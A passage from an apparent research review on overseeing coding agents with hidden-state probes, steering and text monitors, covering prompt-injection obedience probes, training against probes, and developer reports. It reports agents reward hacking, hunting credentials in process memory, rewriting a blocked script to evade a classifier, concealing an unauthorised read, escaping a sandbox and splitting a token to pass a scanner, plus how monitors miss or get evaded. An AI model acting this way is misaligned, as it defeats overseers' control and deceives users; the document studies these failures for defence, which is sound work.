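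A first experiment could reuse an existing vector. When Meek and colleagues used it to push the model towards cheating while it wrote short stories, its characters lied more often, so the vector affects more than test files. Applying it to Qu and colleagues' tasks would show whether it also affects deletions beyond what was requested. If cheating fell but those deletions didn't, developers would need a vector built from examples of authorised and unauthorised writes.

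## Tests against manipulated inputs and under training pressure

If the log of the failing test contains a prompt injection, the agent might obey it or ignore it and fix the test. A probe that detects the injection will raise an alarm in both cases. To stop only the dangerous run, a supervisor needs a probe that predicts whether the agent will obey. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* uses "exposure" for the presence of an injection and "commitment" for the agent's decision to obey it, and reports a probe that detected exposure perfectly but predicted commitment poorly.

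### Reading an instruction and obeying it

The main test used 280 cases from AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files. Forty had no injection. In the other 240, Qwen2.5-7B obeyed the injection 141 times and resisted it 99 times. The model counted as obeying if its next tool call named a tool that the attacker's goal required.

The first probe learned to separate the runs that obeyed from all the others, whether resisted or clean. The table shows how many cases it flagged before the model wrote its call:

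| | Injection present | No injection |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed | 141 of 141 | Not possible |
| Model did not obey | 99 of 99 | 18 of 40 |

The probe detected injections but was poor at distinguishing runs in which the model obeyed them from runs in which it resisted. As the first column shows, it flagged every run of both kinds, and its AUROC for separating them before the tool call was only 0.672. It flagged fewer than half of the clean cases, and a better threshold could have made it an excellent injection detector, because it scored every resisted injection above every clean case (an AUROC of 1.000). A developer who tested it only on obeyed injections and clean runs would probably have missed the problem.

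The remedy was to drop the clean cases and train a new probe only on obeyed and resisted injections. Each case had three steps, with the tool call at the third, so the probe could give at most two steps' warning. Its AUROC was 0.878 two steps before the call and 0.871 one step before, so its predictions did not improve closer to the call. But these steps are checkpoints before a single generated call, so the probe would not necessarily give two actions' warning in a working agent.

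The same comparison on two other models gave these AUROCs:

| Model | First probe, detecting an injection | First probe, predicting obedience | Second probe, predicting obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

Mistral's 0.282 is well below chance. Its first probe tended to rate clean cases as more dangerous than resisted injections, so anyone who used it to detect injections would tend to flag the clean cases instead. Of the 353 safe examples in its training data, 313 were resisted injections, so the probe may have learned to treat signs of a resisted injection as signs of safety.

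The last column overstates the benefit of changing the training examples, because its results also come from a stronger kind of probe. With the original kind, the new examples raised Qwen's score only to 0.763, and OLMo's barely rose, from 0.785 to 0.792.

Hidden states had no clear advantage over visible text in predicting whether the model would obey an injection. On Qwen, a classifier that used word frequencies in the visible text reached an AUROC of 0.855, against the probe's 0.853. Qwen could recognise an injection almost perfectly when prompted, but asking it to predict whether it would obey worked much worse, with an AUROC of 0.615, and 0.442 on four other styles of attack.

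The second probe isn't accurate enough to block calls by itself. At a threshold that caught 90% of the obeyed injections, it also flagged 34% of the resisted ones, and its false alarm rate on clean traffic is unknown. The labels depend on the tool's name, so an injection that changed only the command passed to `bash` would not count. Researchers have defeated monitors of hidden states in other tests, and the attacks here did not adapt to the probe, so these scores are best read as upper limits.

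### When the probe's score enters the reward

In those tests, the model did not change in response to the probe. It does change if developers use the probe in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. The probe's score s can enter the reward as a penalty:

r′ = r − λ s

Here r is the task reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training can raise r′ by making the model behave better, by teaching it to misbehave in ways the probe already misses, or by shifting the hidden states so that the same text gets a lower score.

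The experiment closest to oversight of tool choice comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to solve number puzzles. The answer was in a file that the model was told not to open. The model could also find the answer without the file, because it was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. A probe trained to distinguish forbidden tool calls from permitted ones read the model's hidden states at the start of each call.

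Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten training updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. With the probe's penalty, the model almost stopped opening the file and eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, which the model had not trained on. The original model opened that file in 30% of episodes, and the models trained with a penalty opened it in at most 0.4%.

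The probe's accuracy after training depended on how training used its score. In one version, the score affected only the reward, so training could lower the penalty by making different text more likely. In another, training also adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the score of the same text. Both versions stopped the forbidden reads, but the original probe's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of call, fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the first version and to 0.57 in the second. A supervisor who kept using the original probe on the second model would be close to guessing.

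Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, had much less success with a simple penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on hard programming problems, where it could cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. They used a probe to penalise cheating in one experiment and a language model judge in another, but most runs in both still learned to cheat. In the probe experiment, the model first found forms of cheating that the probe already missed. The model's hidden states shifted later, when cheating was common.

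*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, examined training against deception probes. According to Wong and colleagues, the study found that such training can produce either honesty or evasion, and that hidden states shift around a probe when training directly optimises against it. Wong and colleagues add that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause this shift in their own runs.

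Two differences may explain why the penalty worked better in the puzzles. Fel and colleagues trained one of their probes on examples of the forbidden read, while the simple probe in the programming experiments was trained on other tasks. The honest solution to the puzzles was also easy to learn, whereas the programming model initially solved only about 20% of its problems.

### Conditions that favored honest behavior

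The penalty has to be large enough that cheating doesn't pay even when it succeeds. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks in which a passing solution earned 1 and a failing one earned 0. The probe's score ran from 0 to 1. A cheat that passed and received the maximum score therefore earned 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 it still earned 0.5, more than an honest failure could. In one set of runs, the results on new problems were:

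| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The prompt told the agent to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so the cheating rates don't describe ordinary use. The penalty still had a large effect. Weaker penalties hardly helped or left a lot of cheating, at least over 120 training steps. Cheating fell to zero in the runs that Jiang and colleagues extended with λ = 1.

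Accuracy matters too, but mainly through the kind of errors a monitor makes. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, code that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flagged solution lost 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and the model can solve 35% of the problems honestly. The expected rewards are:

cheating = 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

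The model therefore does better by being honest, provided it can't make the monitor's errors more common. The researchers simulated such monitors by flipping correct labels at random. Even a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which were at least 70% accurate before training. A model can't learn anything from random errors, but a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of cheating each time. For example, the detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) mostly responded to whether a statement was true but also relied on unrelated cues.

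A stronger penalty suppressed more cheating but also tended to shift the hidden states further. In the most extreme setting, 40% of the runs ended with a model that wrote only wrong answers and earned its reward by lowering the probe's score. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them seems better at protecting the probe than at preventing misconduct. The hidden states did not shift, but the model could still learn the kinds of cheating that the probe missed. In the puzzle experiments, even removing every attempt that opened the forbidden file stopped the behavior in only one of three runs.

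Easier tasks also made cheating less common. Without a monitor, all runs learned to cheat when the model could initially solve 20% of the programming problems, but 60% did when it could initially solve 49%. Cheating also began about 70 training steps later on the easier set. A model that often succeeds honestly gets more training in the honest solution before it discovers the shortcut.

Wong and colleagues then tested a probe setup and a judge setup, both with a more sensitive threshold and easier tasks. The probe setup also used discarding, and the judge setup used a more capable judge. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the probe setup cut the rate of that behavior by 22.4 percentage points and the judge setup by 23.2. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the judge setup cut the rate of invented facts by 86.2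 points, but the probe setup cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of such cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model was learning. No method in the study eliminated cheating without lowering performance.

### Models that undo or notice steering

A model can also react to steering while writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B started explaining probability in terms of body positions, wrote that it had made a mistake, and began again with a better answer.

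The steering continued throughout each response. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, and that share rose to 14.8% when the prompt told it to stop if it noticed itself going off topic. The four smaller models restarted and improved their answers in fewer than 1% of responses. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss responses that drifted back to the topic without comment.

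Off-topic text in its own response was enough to make the model restart, so the restarts don't show that it detected the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of off-topic responses to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Steering did make recovery harder, since about half of the steered restarts improved the answer, compared with about 95% of the unsteered ones.

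A coding agent could react in a similar way across turns. If steering makes it list a folder that it was about to delete, the next prompt will contain the user's request and a result that doesn't satisfy it. The agent could then try the deletion again without detecting any interference. When Fayyazi and colleagues prevented violations by steering one turn, most of them still happened within the next six turns, and retries like this may be part of the reason. Nobody has measured restarts when steering is meant to prevent an unauthorised action, so the 3.8% rate may not apply.

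Without special training, models seem to have little ability to notice steering directly. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, added vectors for concepts such as "London" to seven models and asked each one whether anything had been injected. Before training, the models reported an injection in 0% to 8.1% of steered cases. After training on 500 other concepts, they reported one in 43.3% to 95.5% of steered cases, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts. The best model also named the injected concept 71.2% of the time.

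The trained models detected vectors similar in direction to those used in training, but not random ones. The vectors were built from differences between average hidden states, as in most steering experiments on tool choice. A model might therefore learn to detect tool steering too, though the detection experiments didn't test tools.

Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of the models towards wrong answers, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points more often than the originals. This was partly because strong steering made the original models write nonsense, which did not count as the intended answer. After the training, one model also complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%. The extra vulnerability may therefore come from side effects of the training rather than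 from the ability to notice steering.

### How well the defences hold up

A held-out test is informative only if it differs from the training data in ways that matter in use. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, the stronger probe's AUROC for obedience fell from 0.853 in the original setting to 0.572 on the four other attack styles and 0.684 on travel tasks. A simpler probe scored only 0.763 in the original setting, but 0.756 on the other attack styles and 0.837 on travel tasks. A developer who chose by the original score would have picked the worse probe for new attacks. The new attacks included only 33 obeyed injections and the travel tasks only 15, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

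The test also needs to include failed attempts. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of their probe only on cheating that succeeded. When the agent could edit the tests, this version had an AUROC of 0.987 for successful cheating but 0.303 for all attempts, so it usually ranked attempted cheating below honest work on the same problem. A version trained on all attempts, successful or not, had an AUROC of 0.962 for attempts. An unauthorised push by a coding agent should therefore count as a bad case even if the server rejects it.

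Testing a monitor on stored examples isn't enough if developers plan to train against it. Wong and colleagues found that four language-model judges were similarly accurate before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The researchers also built a probe from the outputs of three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, the model did not cheat and its hidden states did not shift around the probe. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating. The cheating rate therefore did not reveal that the hidden states had shifted about as much as they had with the simple probe.

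Using several monitors helps if they rely on different evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained an agent against a text classifier based on word frequencies. By step 240, the classifier's AUROC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of the agent's passing solutions in training were cheats. A probe that wasn't used in this training still flagged 96% of the cheats. Another classifier, based on visible features including the structure of the code, remained accurate when the agent was trained against it, so hidden states aren't the only source of robust evidence.

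Monitors that seem independent can fail together, as the earlier calculation about correlated errors suggests. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy. Three other judges, which the model had never trained against, lost 30% to 34% on the same outputs. All four judges were language models given the same prompt. A second judge from another company is therefore a weaker safeguard than a monitor that uses a different kind of evidence.

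If developers keep one monitor out of training, they can use it to check whether the others still work. They would also have to avoid repeatedly choosing among models by that monitor's score, because this could favor models with problems it misses.

To use a probe for rewards, developers can run it on a frozen copy of the original model that reads the new model's output. Training can then affect the hidden states that the probe reads only by changing the text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement to reduce invented facts in Gemma 3 12B. The full system cut them by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the model inventing less. The rest came from corrections that the monitoring system prompted.

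In a test on harmful requests, Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy of Mistral-7B to supply the reward. The harmfulness score fell from 0.70 to 0.01, while the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. The model also refused 20% of the safe requests in a standard test. With longer training, its answers became repeated refusals or long moral lectures, which the frozen copy scored as harmless. Using a frozen copy protects the probe, but the model can still exploit the reward through what it writes.

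The simplest defence after an update is to retrain the probe. In the puzzle experiments, a new linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 on every updated model, including the one where the old probe had fallen to 0.57. Moving the old probe to another layer would probably not have worked as well. In the tests on harmful answers, where training directly lowered the probe's score, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the penalty acted at layer 19.

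Retraining a probe requires labelled examples that still represent the behaviour of concern. Fel and colleagues passed stored runs from the original model through each updated one, so they could reuse the existing labels. A developer could do the same with a fixed set of authorised and unauthorised pushes and check how the old probe's scores had changed. That would reveal a shift in the hidden states, but not a new kind of unauthorised action that the updated model had learned. To find such actions, the developer would have to label some of the updated model's own runs, preferably with a monitor that wasn't used to train the model.

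## What developers report from agents and monitors in use

Developers of commercial models have published some evidence from probes, monitors and agents in real use. Outsiders can check some of it much better than the rest.

| Report | What it covers | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's paper on probes for Gemini | How well probes recognise harmful requests | The probe designs, by rebuilding them on open models, but not the test data or the live system |
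| Anthropic's system cards | Hidden states of Claude models during destructive actions | Very little, because the weights and most of the transcripts are private |
| Posts on incidents and permission systems | What agents did and what stopped them | The behavior of a released product, by giving it test cases |

### Screening requests to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the probes classified users' messages but not the model's replies. Google used the findings when it put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

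Cyberattacks are hard for probes to detect because a request to exploit a flaw can look much like a request to fix one. So the researchers tested the probes on ordinary coding traffic, real attacks, and harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. When they set thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The biggest problem was length. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

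score = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens, hⱼ is the hidden state at token j, and w is the list of learned weights. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up 1/18,000 of the average. This probe missed 99% of the harmful requests that the researchers placed among whole code repositories.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still takes an average. The researchers' MultiMax probe takes the highest score along each of several learned directions vₖ and adds them up:

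score = Σₖ maxⱼ (vₖ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the hidden state after a small network transforms it. Another design computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest-scoring window. The researchers selected this second design for further tests.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
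| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Taking the highest score stops harmless text from diluting a harmful request, but longer prompts contain more harmless tokens that could trigger a false alarm. A version of MultiMax with 20 directions flagged 82% of the long ordinary prompts.

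Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the hidden states did not fit in the accelerators' memory. For example, if a model stores 4,000 numbers per token at two bytes each, one layer's hidden states for a million-token prompt take up 8 gigabytes.

Kramár and colleagues' main results support their claim that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language models, but not their claim, made in places, that the probes also outperform them. On their weighted measure of error, the selected probe scored 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

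The probe was most useful when combined with a judge. The combined system accepts the probe's verdict when its score is very low or very high, and sends uncertain cases to Flash. When it sent 8% of requests to Flash, its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. One such combination did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. These figures come from test sets, some built from real traffic, rather than from the live system.

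### From judging requests to judging actions

The lesson about length should also apply to coding agents. A dangerous `git push` takes up a few tokens at the end of a context that may contain hundreds of thousands of harmless ones, so a probe that averages over the whole context would probably miss it. A developer could run the probe only on the tokens of the latest call, which would also stop a false alarm on an old log from recurring at every later step.

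The multi-turn attacks resemble an agent's run more closely than the single requests do. They begin with harmless or ambiguous messages and become malicious over several turns. Every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of them, and Flash missed a larger share of them than of short attacks.

The Gemini probes detect requests for help with an attack. Their labels can't be reused for a coding agent's actions, because whether pushing code is harmful depends on what the user authorised. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions, but a text classifier did slightly better.

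An agent also takes many actions for each request, so false alarms add up. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. If it flagged ordinary actions at the same rate and its errors were independent, about half of 100-action runs would have at least one false alarm.

### What Anthropic read during destructive actions

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report published with the model, Anthropic examined hidden states from Claude Code sessions and training runs in which earlier versions of the model took destructive or unauthorised actions. The company believes these actions were much rarer and less severe in the final version.

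The researchers used a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way through the model. They also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe a single hidden state in words. They warn that the verbaliser's descriptions can include invented details, so they give more weight to concepts that recur across many tokens.

In one session, a user asked the agent to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the agent lacked the credentials to sign it. When the agent reported this, the user replied that it had pushed signed commits before. The agent then searched the files for access tokens and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it. A feature related to security risks and data leaks became active when the agent first inspected that process, and it grew stronger during the memory scan. An alarm based on this feature could have gone off before the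 scan, but the commands were suspicious enough that a text monitor could probably have raised one at the same point.

The readings were harder to interpret in another session, where a text classifier had stopped the agent from writing a script that skipped permission checks. The agent agreed with the block, then wrote a version that let the user add the forbidden setting at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy activated, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. The text classifier blocked the second version too, so stopping the agent did not require reading its hidden states.

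In a third case, the agent had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The agent then submitted the answer and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. A probe would probably have missed the unauthorised read but might have caught the cover-up.

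Anthropic also used features to review training. It regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those in which a feature of concern reached the top 1% of its usual range. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way but never used the features as a training signal. This avoids the direct pressure on a probe that Wong and colleagues studied.

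This is the most realistic published evidence on hidden states during unauthorised actions, but it consists of selected cases. Anthropic does not report recall or a false positive rate for the readings, so we can't tell from them how a live alarm would perform.

### Steering the same model

To test what caused destructive actions, Anthropic took real Claude Code transcripts and cut them off just before such an action, for example force-pushing over another developer's branch. An earlier version of the model then continued each transcript with and without steering. Steering with vectors for calm emotions, such as "peaceful", made the model reason less before acting and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

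The effects seem to have been small. *Section 4b*, a reader's summary of the card, estimates from the charts that calm emotions raised the rate of destructive calls by about 4% and that the other vectors lowered it by 5% to 6%. The charts compare adding a vector with subtracting it, so adding one probably has a smaller effect.

Positive emotion vectors were also more active just before destructive actions in runs without steering, by up to about 0.6 standard deviations according to the summary. If the scores were normally distributed, that difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66, which is too low for an alarm.

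In the session where the agent hunted for credentials, Anthropic found that steering the model away from the "unsafe and risky code" feature made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Surprisingly, steering it towards the feature also reduced the hunting, because the model more often refused to continue. In some other settings, steering moderately towards such a feature increased the bad behavior, while steering more strongly led to refusals. A supervisor who relied on a feature's label to choose the direction and strength of steering could therefore make the behavior worse.

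The effects of individual features also often changed during training, so a developer would need to retest a steering vector on each new model version.

Reasoning before acting generally made destructive actions less likely. A harness might therefore prevent some of these actions, without access to hidden states, by prompting the agent to reason about the risks before running any command that is hard to reverse. Anthropic didn't test this as a separate safeguard.

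Anthropic also used steering to check its own tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The researchers found signs of such recognition in 7.6% of turns in their automated audits, but in only about 0.3% of turns in a sample of internal Claude Code sessions. When they suppressed vectors related to this recognition, misaligned behavior in the audits rose moderately. An overseer can use steering this way before release without relying on it during live work.

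### Later Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability work indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive, but detecting signs of the problem had not enabled Anthropic to remove it. The finding is encouraging for probes because the hidden state seems to carry a relevant signal, though the same signal may also appear when an agent works around a restriction for a legitimate reason.

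In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. By September, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cited increased uncertainty, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

### An OpenAI model that kept looking for a way out

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is about an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI's account involves text and sandboxes rather than hidden states.

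In one task, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only on Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. Outsiders can confirm part of this story because the pull request was public, and other participants used the method in their own entries.

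In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an authentication token in its code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rebuilt it when the code ran. It said in its reasoning and in comments to the user that this was to get past the scanner, so a text monitor reading either could have caught it. Anthropic's monitor ignores the agent's explanations and would have had to recognise the evasion from the code.

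OpenAI says limited, monitored use revealed these problems, but does not specify who or what first noticed each one. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI says each step can look acceptable even when the steps together do something the user would not approve of.

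OpenAI then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It gave no error rate. One missed command would have killed every process that the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out, so the low severity may be partly due to luck.

OpenAI doesn't mention hidden states in the post, and nobody has shown that a probe can recognise an unsafe plan spread over hours of work.

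### Permission prompts and text monitors

Coding agents have traditionally asked the user to approve each risky action as a safeguard. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In auto mode, a text monitor decides instead of the user. Anthropic began making this mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps.

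To compare the two, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It later gave the same commands to auto mode. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
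| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers also became less careful, blocking about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding their review to auto mode would have helped little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own code.

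Auto mode's monitor works in two stages, much like the combined system for Gemini. A fast stage gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower one reasons about the calls that the fast stage flags. In an earlier post, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| Stages used | Ordinary calls flagged | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
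| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage dismisses about 95% of the fast stage's false alarms and keeps about 89% of the real overeager actions that the fast stage catches. To replace the fast stage, a probe would have to match its error rates on similar traffic while using less computation. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

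In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. A probe might not help if the agent had misread the request in the same way.

Auto mode did much worse in an outside test, described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side to test the boundary between them. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). The test was deliberately harder than ordinary use, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's.

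Many of the misses happened because the monitor never saw the action. Auto mode lets some actions through without a check, including edits to files inside the project. Of the unauthorised actions that should have reached the monitor, it missed 70%. Combined with the totals, this implies that it missed 64 of 91 and that another 51 bypassed it, which no improvement to the monitor could have caught. A probe could read the hidden state before every action with little extra computation, which may be the best argument for using one here. Anthropic could also run a text monitor on every action, but that would take more computation.

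Giving a monitor more information about the agent's surroundings can also improve it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the monitor more details, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained uncommitted work, and the share of all attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. But even without auto mode, only about 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the monitor's effectiveness.

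Anthropic calls the component of auto mode that scans tool results for injected instructions a probe, but neither of the two posts on auto mode specifies whether it reads hidden states. If it does, it is an example of a hidden-state probe in everyday use in a coding agent, though it checks what the agent reads rather than the action the agent is about to take.

### Who can read the hidden states

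Only the developer of a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, or the developer's cloud partner, can read or change the model's hidden states, so customers have to rely on text monitors, permission rules and sandboxes. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can also use probes and steering. Academic experiments on tool choice use open models for the same reason.

A text monitor also costs more to run than a probe, because it has to process the agent's conversation with a second model, while a probe uses numbers that the agent's model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the text monitor could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. Most of a probe's cost comes before it is in use, when the developer collects labels, trains the probe and sets the threshold. The developer has to repeat some of that work with each model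 update.

A provider could offer customers some of the benefit without giving them access to the weights by returning a risk score with each tool call. The customer's harness could then hold calls that score above a chosen threshold. The customer could test the score in a sandbox with pairs of authorised and unauthorised actions, but would still need permission rules in the harness.
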